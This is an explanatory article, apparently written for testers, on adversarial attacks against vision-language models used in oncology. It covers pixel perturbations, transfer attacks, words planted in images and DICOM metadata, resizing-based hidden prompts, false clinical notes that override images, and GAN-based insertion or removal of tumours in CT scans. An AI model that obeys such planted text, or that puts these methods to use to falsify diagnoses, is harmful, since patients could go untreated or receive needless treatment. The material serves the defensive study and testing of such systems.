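# Adversarial attacks on medical AI that reads images and text: how they work and how to test for them

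## Clinical models that read images and text, and what counts as an attack

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a CT slice and a question about the liver, it returns a sentence, a paragraph or a whole draft report. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work as VLMs when a user attaches a picture, and some companies now build VLMs only for medicine. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, made to cause a wrong output. In oncology, the most worrying error is reporting healthy tissue in a patient who has a tumour. An attacker can try to cause this error by changing the image, the text or both.

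### How a VLM gets from a scan to an answer

Given one slice of a liver CT and the question "Is there a lesion?", the software first scales the slice to a fixed size and cuts it into square patches. One version of CLIP, a family of image-text models from OpenAI, uses images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. A CT slice normally has 512 by 512 pixels, so scaling it down to that size removes some detail before the model computes anything.

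A VLM's image encoder turns an image into the vectors that the language part works on. It gives each patch of the image a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. In every layer, a step called attention recomputes each patch's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the patches, so a change in one corner of the image can affect how the encoder represents a tumour in another.

The language model cannot use the image vectors directly, so a small trained network, the projector, maps them into the same space as the word vectors. The software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The language model then receives the image and word vectors as one sequence. Some designs keep the image vectors out of that sequence, and the language model accesses them through extra attention layers.

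From this input the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. With v for the image vectors, x for the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

P(y | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) · p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) · …

This product gives its diagnosis as ordinary text, with no separate output for it and no threshold that a hospital could inspect or adjust. The first words of an answer also strongly influence the rest. Once an answer begins with "No", the most likely continuation describes a normal liver, so an attacker may need to change only a word or two of the output.

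### Contrastive models and fusion classifiers

Not every model that takes an image and text can write. A contrastive image-text model, of which CLIP is the best-known example, scores how well an image matches a sentence. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The score is the cosine similarity of the image vector u and the text vector w:

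s = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The similarity score runs from −1 to 1. To classify a tissue slide, a user writes one sentence for adenocarcinoma and one for normal mucosa and picks whichever scores higher. A contrastive model cannot draft a report on its own, but developers often reuse its image encoder as the front end of a VLM. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Background Matters* that general-purpose VLMs often inherit weaknesses from their image encoders.

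Fusion classifiers process an image in one branch and text, such as a clinical note, in another, then combine the two to output probabilities for a fixed set of labels (e.g. benign or malignant). In early fusion, the model combines features from both branches before classifying. In late fusion, each branch makes its own prediction and another trained model combines them, while an ensemble sums the predictions. A false clinical note enters the calculation at a different point in each design, so a tester needs to know which one a product uses.

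### What oncology does with these models in late 2026

In the first study of attacks on VLMs in oncology, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues covered CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, endoscopy of the gut, photographs of melanoma and stained tissue. They expected VLMs to interpret images, act as scribes and support decisions. VLMs could also help prepare for a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment, because somebody has to condense scans, slides and notes into one summary.

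Drafting radiology reports is the use closest to routine practice, and its appeal is that it saves time. In a study of AIRead, a Korean model, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays and saved an average of 14 seconds per image, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The company Harrison.ai says its own drafts cut reporting time by 49%, though that figure comes from a pilot study. Its software uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports, according to the company's release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Someone could alter any of these inputs.

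The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative devices, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026. The agency's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, and its pathology panel reviewed 9, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

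A product built on a foundation model (a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks) is not necessarily a VLM. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for a chest X-ray tool that is built on a foundation model and detects and localises suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). That task is older and narrower than writing about an image.

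Two clearances seem to conflict with the statement that no authorised device is generative. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first software device with patient-facing large language models. UpDoc's product follows up patients between visits, so it matters less here. The second clearance is closer to oncology. Discoveries in Health Policy's *How Far Away are AI-Generated Pathology Reports* (2026) describes a DeepHealth breast-ultrasound tool, reportedly cleared in July 2026, that describes lesions and generates findings and impressions. That account is AI-written, and the blog warns readers not to treat it as a standard of truth. It might still be consistent with the statement that no authorised device is generative, because software can assemble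 a report from fixed descriptors without a generative model. A buyer would do better to ask the manufacturer how the software produces its text than to rely on either source.

Several VLMs have instead received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with the agency, flexible trial design and faster review. The designation does not permit sale, and only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached marketing authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's release. Cognita's chest X-ray model was the first generative model in radiology to receive it, in March 2026, according to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026). Aidoc's First Read followed in June for four life-threatening findings, and Harrison.ai in November. MedTech Dive also reports a designation for a Modella AI tool that analyses pathology images together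 with clinical data, which is the closest of these to cancer diagnosis.

Such models are already used with patients despite lacking authorisation. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that radiology practices use draft-reporting tools in studies that ethics boards have approved. One hospital group was about to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

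Other countries have gone further. In June 2026, South Korea approved M4CXR, a generative model that drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. Its maker, Deepnoid, says a retrospective trial found the model's rate of incorrect diagnoses no worse than that of radiologists, according to Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*. In the European Union, the Berlin company Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. This software triages scans rather than drafting reports, but it removes the person who might have noticed a manipulated result. Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the software, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

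The FDA is still asking how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was open for comment until 19 October 2026, and the agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance. Under existing rules, software that analyses images directly remains a regulated device, while some tools that summarise a radiologist's written findings may be regulated less strictly, according to an expert in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. This distinction matters to testers because the same underlying model could be regulated either way, depending on whether it receives the scan or only the text.

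The FDA does not oversee commercial chatbots. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. It is unclear how many doctors or patients give them scans or photographs of moles. The article's only usage figure is that nearly a quarter of language-model users in a published study had used one for mental health. That figure does not measure how often people upload images.

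### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to pixel values that alters the model's output. A mammogram with faint noise added, which a radiologist would read as before but for which the model reports no mass, is an example. If I is the original image and δ the change, the altered image is I + δ, with the condition that

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Researchers usually give it as a fraction of 255 grey levels, so at 16/255 no pixel may become more than 16 levels lighter or darker.

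Prompt injection, which needs no such computation, is text that someone other than a model's legitimate user or operator places in its input to change what it does. For example, someone with access to an image archive might write in pale letters at the margin of a liver scan that the model should call the liver healthy. Clusmann and colleagues define prompt injection more loosely, as a user adding a hidden instruction. The narrower definition is more useful in a hospital, where the user is normally the doctor whom the attack deceives.

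Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and use them to calculate how each pixel affects the output. For example, someone who downloads an open dermatology model can work out which pixels of a melanoma photograph to darken to change the model's answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the replies, as when someone with an ordinary account sends altered endoscopy pictures to a chatbot.

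A transfer attack is computed on one model and used against another. An attacker might compute noise for a chest X-ray on a free, downloadable encoder, then submit the altered image to a hospital's closed model. Ghosh and colleagues computed changes on four CLIP encoders and tried them on six VLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two medical models. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore weaker protection than it may seem, particularly if the model derives from the same base model as a public one.

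Attacks also differ in whether any wrong answer counts as success (untargeted) or only the one the attacker chose (targeted), such as "benign" for a particular patient's biopsy.

VLMs often make mistakes without being attacked, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack. On unaltered images of confirmed cancers, the models that Clusmann and colleagues tested failed to report the lesion in between 17% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 41% (Reka Core) of answers. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten newer models that draft reports, told Palmer that they are generally poor at measuring findings and locating them precisely. To show that an attack works, a tester therefore has to run the same image with and without the change. Incidental injection falls between error and attack. Text or marks mislead the model as they would in an attack, but nobody meant harm.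 For example, an old annotation on a scan may name a diagnosis that doctors have since ruled out.

A jailbreak tries to elicit forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the person attempting it is usually the user. A diagnostic attack instead aims for a sentence like "No focal lesion", which the model should produce for every healthy patient, so a filter for forbidden content will not catch it. Ghosh and colleagues criticize research on jailbreaks and prompt injection for typically focusing on harmful content and neglecting diagnostic reasoning. The criticism fits jailbreak research but applies less well to prompt injection, since the 2025 oncology study had already targeted the diagnosis. Data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from, and model stealing, which copies a model through its answers, are also security problems, but the tests described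 here do not cover them because neither alters the input of a finished model to change a diagnosis.

Attacks on image classifiers came first. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to compute perturbations from a model's gradients, which measure how much each pixel influences the output, and others refined it over the next few years. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to medicine in 2018, attacking classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. These models took only images, so an attacker could change only pixels. By 2023 researchers were transferring perturbations to general-purpose VLMs, including Google's Bard. In 2025 Clusmann and colleagues showed that plain words hidden in the image or the prompt could make Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core overlook cancers. The transfer attack by Ghosh and colleagues followed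 in 2026 against a newer generation. Neither study covers the successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that developers have since released.

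## Why images expose weaknesses that text checks miss

A common safeguard for language models is a filter that searches typed text for suspicious instructions before the model receives it. An attacker can get around this filter in several ways when the input includes an image. They can change the image's pixels or put words in the picture, where the filter does not look. They can also write innocent-looking text that passes the filter but leads the model to disregard a correct image. Processing steps such as resizing may also make the scan that reaches the model differ from the one on the clinician's screen. Experiments leave little doubt that changing pixels and putting words in pictures can work. The evidence on conflicting text is more mixed, and there is little evidence on processing steps other than resizing.

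### Many small changes add up

An attacker can change an image in tiny steps, such as making a pixel one grey level lighter. With access to the model's parameters, the attacker can calculate for all pixels at once whether lightening or darkening each one would do more damage. Sentences can't be changed so gradually, because the attacker has to swap whole words or characters, and most swaps alter the meaning or look odd. Gradients can suggest which word to replace, but the attacker must then try out candidates.

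Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why this works with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a high score means "lesion". To lower it, the attacker subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

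Δs = −ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A larger image leaves ε unchanged but adds terms to the sum. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 8/255, the score shifts by about 10.6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this shift can lower the probability of a lesion from 99% to about 0.2%.

If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is ε × 0.001 × √338,688, or about 0.02, and the probability stays at 99%. Tests with random noise therefore can't replace tests with deliberate attacks.

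The argument is exact for truly linear models. Goodfellow's team trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack had to change pixels by up to a quarter of the full grey scale because the images were tiny. On a photograph, changing pixels by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to make the deep network GoogLeNet give a different label.

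The example keeps the weights at 0.001 whatever the size of the image, but developers normally start training real networks with weights that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. (For 338,688 inputs this gives weights of about 0.0017, so 0.001 is a reasonable order of magnitude.) The shift then grows with √n rather than n, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the shift instead of quadrupling it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this for untrained networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. In their experiments, the effect persisted after ordinary training and faded only under strong regularisation, which here means a penalty on large gradients. Prolonged training sometimes raised accuracy while badly damaging robustness, so a vendor's improved accuracy figure doesn't show that a model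 is robust.

Networks are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear approximation predicted the damage from small changes well. Both findings can be true, because a line made of many short segments may still be nearly straight. Attackers do not need to settle the question, because the one-step method FGSM relies on the linear approximation, while its successor PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step.

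Newer experiments support the prediction about image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and attacked a range of image classifiers. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution increased. This is a concern in oncology, where an attacker will usually want a specific answer such as "benign". It is still unclear whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the way developers build networks. The vulnerability itself is very well established, and the linear argument is best treated as a rough guide to its size.

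### Words inside the picture

VLMs can read text in images, which is useful for forms, charts and screenshots. The same ability lets them read a patient's name burned into an ultrasound image, or a sentence an attacker wrote in the margin. These words arrive as pixels, so a filter on typed text never processes them.

The model also has no reliable way to treat instructions in an image as mere content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by marking a value as data in advance, so that the database never executes it. Language models offer no such guarantee, because they predict the next token from everything in the input, whoever wrote it. He concludes that developers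 may never fully prevent prompt injection, and he warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

Many VLMs use special markers to show where an image begins and ends. These identify the type of input but don't stop the model from following an instruction inside it. Training can make that less likely but can't rule it out. *ASIDE* (2025) cites earlier tests in which no language model reliably separated instructions from data. It proposes changing the architecture to rotate the vectors of all data tokens, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. If this works at scale, the missing boundary is more a design choice than an unavoidable limit. The proposal is for language models, so a VLM would need an equivalent for image vectors.

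A false finding written on a scan could mislead even a model that perfectly separates instructions from data. Because the finding is a statement rather than an instruction, the model could correctly classify it as data and still accept it as evidence.

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten VLMs whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, with and without radiology-report text in the images. With visible text, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study. Text that human reviewers could not perceive cut median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43. The attacks mostly caused false alarms, so the results do not show how often the models would miss a tumour. The abstract does not name the ten models, so a buyer cannot tie the results to a product.

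Models can be more likely to follow text in an image than the same text typed. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as an image of that text. They measured how often each model followed the passage in each format, then divided the difference between the two rates by their sum. On two datasets, this gap favoured the image by 43% and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 15% and 4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o followed the image more on one dataset and typed text more on the other, while the older LLaVA models followed typed text more. In a separate test, harmful requests succeeded an average of 7 percentage points more often as images. One plausible explanation is that safety training on typed text carries over only partly to text in images.

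This weakness has the most direct clinical evidence of any that images add, because both the MRI study and the 2025 oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues planted words in medical images and checked the resulting diagnosis.

### When image and text disagree

A scan may show a mass while the accompanying note describes a normal liver. The model has to produce one answer, and if it follows the note over the scan, an attacker who can edit only the note can change that answer.

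Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They added text that supported the right answer, text that supported a wrong one, or irrelevant text, along with a warning that the text might contain errors. Their text preference ratio covers the cases where the image alone and the text alone lead to different answers:

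TPR = (share following the text) / (share following the text + share following the image)

The table gives results for everyday photographs with false text.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |

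The paper calls this pattern "blind faith in text", and LLaVA shows it much more strongly than Claude Sonnet. Telling a model to focus on the image barely helped. Qwen2-VL-7B's average preference for text was 16.8% when the model was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image.

The experiment also gives text an advantage, since the false passage states an answer outright while the model must work out what the image shows. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They measured each model's preference between two answers with the text alone, with the image alone and with neither, then predicted its preference when it had both:

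s = βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ + π₀

Here eₜ and eᵥ are the evidence from text and image in log-odds, βₜ and βᵥ are their weights, and π₀ is the model's preference before it receives any evidence. Suppose a note supports "benign" with a strength of 4, the image supports "malignant" with a strength of 2, and the model gives text a weight of only 0.6 and images a weight of 1. With no prior preference, the result is 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, so the model still answers "benign".

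The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash). On clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, but Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight. A model with no built-in preference for text can therefore still follow it often.

Small or faint tumours provide weak image evidence, which may make a model more likely to follow conflicting text. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on blurred images. When the model had only the images, blurring lowered its accuracy gradually. When conflicting text was present, the same blurring made it switch sharply from the image's answer to the text's. The experiment did not use medical images.

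Other work casts doubt on any general rule about whether models favour text or images. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the image or the text progressively harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. On charts paired with conflicting reports, all six, along with GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, moved away from degraded images more strongly. The order of the sources also matters, but its effect varies, so testers should try both orders. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed text more when it came before the image, whereas many of the open models that Lee and colleagues tested favoured whichever source came last.

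Researchers have proposed several causes. Deng and colleagues point to training data that contains far more pure text than image-text pairs. *When Language Overrules* (2025) suggests that many redundant image tokens dilute the attention each one receives. Attention measurements loosely fit this explanation. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026), adding text cut the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's attention that went to a diagram from 8.1% to 3.9%. But attention is only an indirect measure of influence, and none of these explanations predicts whether a new model will favor text or images, so each product needs to be tested on its own task.

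### The scan on the screen and the scan in the model

A clinician can zoom in on a full-resolution scan and adjust its contrast, but the model receives a version that software has already processed, usually a smaller one.

Resizing is the best-studied difference. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the smaller image and discards the rest. If software reduces a mammogram of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels to 336 by 336 this way, the model receives less than 1% of the original pixels. An attacker could alter just those pixels, and a person looking at the whole image might notice nothing. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces such attacks to this unequal use of pixels. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the target size. Area scaling, which averages over all the pixels, largely prevents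 these attacks.

More recent attacks use resizing to reveal instructions. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusts an image according to the target model's replies, and reports a success rate of 84.5% across different scaling factors. By contrast, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that their attack worked often only when images were shrunk to a very small size. They hid text in pictures of textured scenes and counted a success when a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the image was shrunk. Across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus-02-15 and Gemini-3-Flash, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

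The two studies are not directly comparable, since Zhao's team fixed its images before querying any target. Its figures suggest that this kind of attack poses little threat to a product that processes images at 336 pixels or more, though one that also makes thumbnails could be exposed. When Gemini-3-Flash controlled a web browser, it detected the hidden text in 68% of cases but took a related action in 4%. Area scaling did not help in a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the attack succeeded 67% of the time with it and 68% without, probably because the hidden words form a coarse pattern that survives averaging.

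CT scans raise a further problem. They record density in Hounsfield units over a range of several thousand, far more than a screen can show at once. A viewer therefore displays only a chosen window and converts each density h to a grey level:

g = 255 × (h − lower edge of window) / (width of window)

Anything below the window appears black and anything above it appears white. A liver lesion 20 units darker than its surroundings differs from them by 32 grey levels in a window 160 units wide. If the software prepares the model's copy with a window 2,000 units wide, the difference falls below 3 grey levels, which is less than the budget of 8 in the worked example above. Marks with densities outside the radiologist's window would be invisible on the screen but could appear in the model's copy.

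Metadata can cause similar mismatches. Medical images normally come as DICOM files, which store the pixels together with fields such as the study description and the suggested display window. Editing the window fields may change the picture the model receives without changing the stored pixels. Some software might also copy descriptive fields into the prompt, where a filter that checks only the user's question would miss them. These risks are inferred from how the files and displays work, and the resizing studies did not test them. A tester should therefore save the exact image and prompt that reach the model and compare them with what the clinician sees.

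### Does a second input make the model safer?

Adding a second input may make a model harder to fool, because an attacker who manipulates one input must still outweigh the evidence from the other. Suppose the scan supports "tumour" with a strength of 3 in log-odds and the note supports it with a strength of 2. An attack that lowers the image score by 4 would fool a model that had only the scan, since the score would fall to −1. With the note included, the total is still 1 in favour of a tumour.

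In the photograph test by Deng and colleagues, accurate text raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79% to 92%, while false text lowered it to 29%. At those rates, adding text improves average accuracy only if fewer than about one passage in five is false. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some with false or irrelevant text, the model scored 77% without text, 88% with accurate text and 71% with false text, which raised that threshold to about three in five. This is the best evidence that a model can learn to use a second source without depending on it, but the test questions were built in the same way as the training examples. Average accuracy is also a limited guide to safety, because an attacker chooses which patient gets the false note.

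A second input can protect a patient only if it contains information relevant to the question and the model uses both inputs. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered chest X-ray questions correctly 83% of the time with the text alone, and their accuracy stayed at 83% when the image was added.

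There must also be a limit on how far one input can move the answer. A shift of 10.6, as in the linear example, would overwhelm a note that contributes 2. The additive formula that Barua and colleagues fitted has no such limit. Letting the weight of one source depend on the other hardly improved the formula's predictions, which suggests that the models do not give a text less weight when a clear image contradicts it. A radiologist might check whether the note belongs to another patient. A product could flag such conflicts for review, but its developer would have to add that feature.

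Finally, the sources must be independent, both in origin and in who can alter them. A pathology result from a separate laboratory system may qualify, but a draft report that another AI model produced from the same altered scan does not, because the attack has already influenced it.

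## Listing the inputs and who could alter them

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can alter, what they know and what they want. Writing one is the first step of any test because it determines which attacks are worth trying. For example, a hospital that gets most of its scans from outside clinics would learn little from a test that only adds instructions to the clinician's question.

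### An example: a tumour-board assistant

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a tumour-board assistant, a VLM that summarises each patient's case before the specialists meet. One patient had surgery for bowel cancer two years ago, and a new CT shows a spot in the liver. The assistant receives CT images from an outside clinic, an image of the biopsy slide, the pathology report and passages from treatment guidelines, which its software retrieves from a library. A clinician asks whether the spot is a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere) and what treatment the guidelines recommend, and the assistant replies with a one-page summary. The biopsy has confirmed a metastasis, so a tester knows the right answer.

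The tester should list the inputs that the software actually sends to the model. They can ask the vendor to log one complete request, then trace each item to the person or program that created it and to everyone who could have changed it since.

This may turn up inputs that nobody mentioned, such as text from a DICOM file's header (the fields stored with the pixels). Most VLM services accept only ordinary two-dimensional images, according to *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers*, so a program has to choose slices from the CT and convert them. It might discard the header or copy parts of it into the prompt. In *All-in-one medical image-to-image translation*, researchers gave their model a template sentence filled automatically with keywords, some from DICOM files. Their system converts one type of scan into another and makes no diagnoses, but a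 diagnostic product could build its prompts the same way. Anyone able to edit the header could then add text to the prompt.

| Input | Who can write to it | Would a clinician see a change? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the CT and slide images | The outside clinic, anyone with access to the image archive or network, the conversion software | Not if the change is tiny or a realistic fake | Pixel changes |
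| Words burnt into an image | The same people, and the scanner's operator | Yes if the text is large, often not if it is pale or very small | Planted words |
| Slide labels and pen marks | Laboratory staff, the slide scanner's software | Yes, if the viewer shows that part of the slide | Misleading labels and context |
| DICOM headers and file metadata | The scanner's operator, scheduling staff, any program that handles the file | Rarely, because viewers show only some fields | Planted words |
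| Pathology report and notes | The pathologist, typists, other hospitals, AI tools that draft text | Only by checking the original or noticing a conflict with the images | Misleading context; image and text together |
| Earlier images in the conversation | Whoever supplied them | Only by going back to them | Planted words |
| Retrieved guidelines | The publisher, the library's maintainer, any website owner if the software searches the web | Only by opening the source | Image and text together |
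| The clinician's question and the vendor's standing instructions | The clinician, the vendor, a browser extension | Not if the change happens after the clinician presses "send" | Planted words |
| Training data | Everyone who contributes or labels examples | No | Questions to the supplier |

Researchers have tested some of the less obvious inputs. Clusmann and colleagues planted text in the image sent before the one they asked about, which misled the models less often than planting it in the image they asked about. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on skin images with false diagnoses in their metadata. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, the attackers changed the instructions that a third party's software adds to each question, unseen by the user. That study used only text, and its models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are long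 out of date, but most current products still add such instructions.

### Routes to the inputs

An attacker may not need to enter the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside providers routinely create some of a patient's images and send them through a server or on a CD or DVD, which may be unprotected. In the example, anyone who handles the disc on its way from the clinic, including the patient, could alter the CT.

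The images may leave the hospital again when the assistant calls a model on another company's servers, which the hospital's security does not cover. If clinicians use the assistant through a web browser, a malicious extension could change the prompt before the browser sends it.

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which receives them from the scanners and sends them to radiologists' screens. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) distinguish between altering stored files and altering them as they cross the network. A tester should consider both, because securing the archive does not protect a scan that someone changes before it arrives. Their quick search found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach from the internet, though those counts are at least seven years old. They also cite a report that attributed 56%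 of cyberattacks on health care to insiders, who may already have the access they need.

### Motives, and which wrong answer they call for

Motives matter to a tester because they determine what output an attacker wants from the model. Mirsky and colleagues describe an extortionist who alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Someone who wants a politician to resign could add a tumour to the politician's scan, and someone committing insurance fraud could add an injury to their own. A murderer could remove a tumour from the victim's scan so that it goes untreated. Clusmann and colleagues list cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyberwarfare as potential attackers.

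People can also profit from making disease look either worse or milder. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagine a dermatologist who makes harmless moles look malignant to get paid for removing them. A drug company might make tumours look smaller after treatment so that a trial succeeds. An insurer might make a disease look milder to avoid paying for surgery. The tumour-board assistant therefore needs tests for false metastases as well as missed ones.

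The preprint supported these scenarios with attacks on three image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 91%, 95% and 88%. White-box attacks cut accuracy to zero on all three, and attacks computed on a separately trained copy of each model cut it to 0.01%, 15% and 38%. The team also computed a visible patch that worked on any image, and suggested that an eye doctor could stick one on the camera lens. This would change the image before the file exists, so a later check for edited files would find nothing wrong.

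A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the argument again in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). They had found no sophisticated attacks of this kind in health care, but argued that American billing already rewards cruder versions. Many providers bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, and they put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. Some manipulation is not clearly dishonest. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to list its component diseases instead.

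Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected an arms race between insurers and fraudsters. If an insurer required a melanoma classifier to approve each removal, fraudsters might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer began checking whose mole it was, they would make invisible changes to the right patient's photograph instead. This prediction assumes that insurers let software decide, so it applies more to claims processing than to a tumour board.

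### CT-GAN and what followed

Unlike Finlayson's group, who added noise that only a model would detect, Mirsky and colleagues changed the anatomy in lung CTs. Their software cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap with generated tissue, with or without a tumour. The generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fakes and another learns to tell them from real images. They took the training data from a free collection of 888 scans.

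Three radiologists who did not know about the manipulation then read 80 scans, and a lung-cancer screening model analysed the same scans. The software had added tumours to 30 of them, removed tumours from 30 and left 20 unaltered. According to the study's table of results by patient, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. The screening model was wrong about all 30 additions and 26 of the 30 removals.

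The paper's summaries differ slightly from these counts. For removals, the table implies a success rate of 90% against the radiologists, but the introduction gives 94% and the results section gives an average of 95.8%.

The radiologists then read 20 more scans, this time knowing about the attack. According to the introduction, they still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the introduction's figures. With three readers and only five scans of each kind, those lower figures would mean 9 and 13 misdiagnoses out of 15 readings. A warning may help against added tumours, but the sample is too small to say how much.

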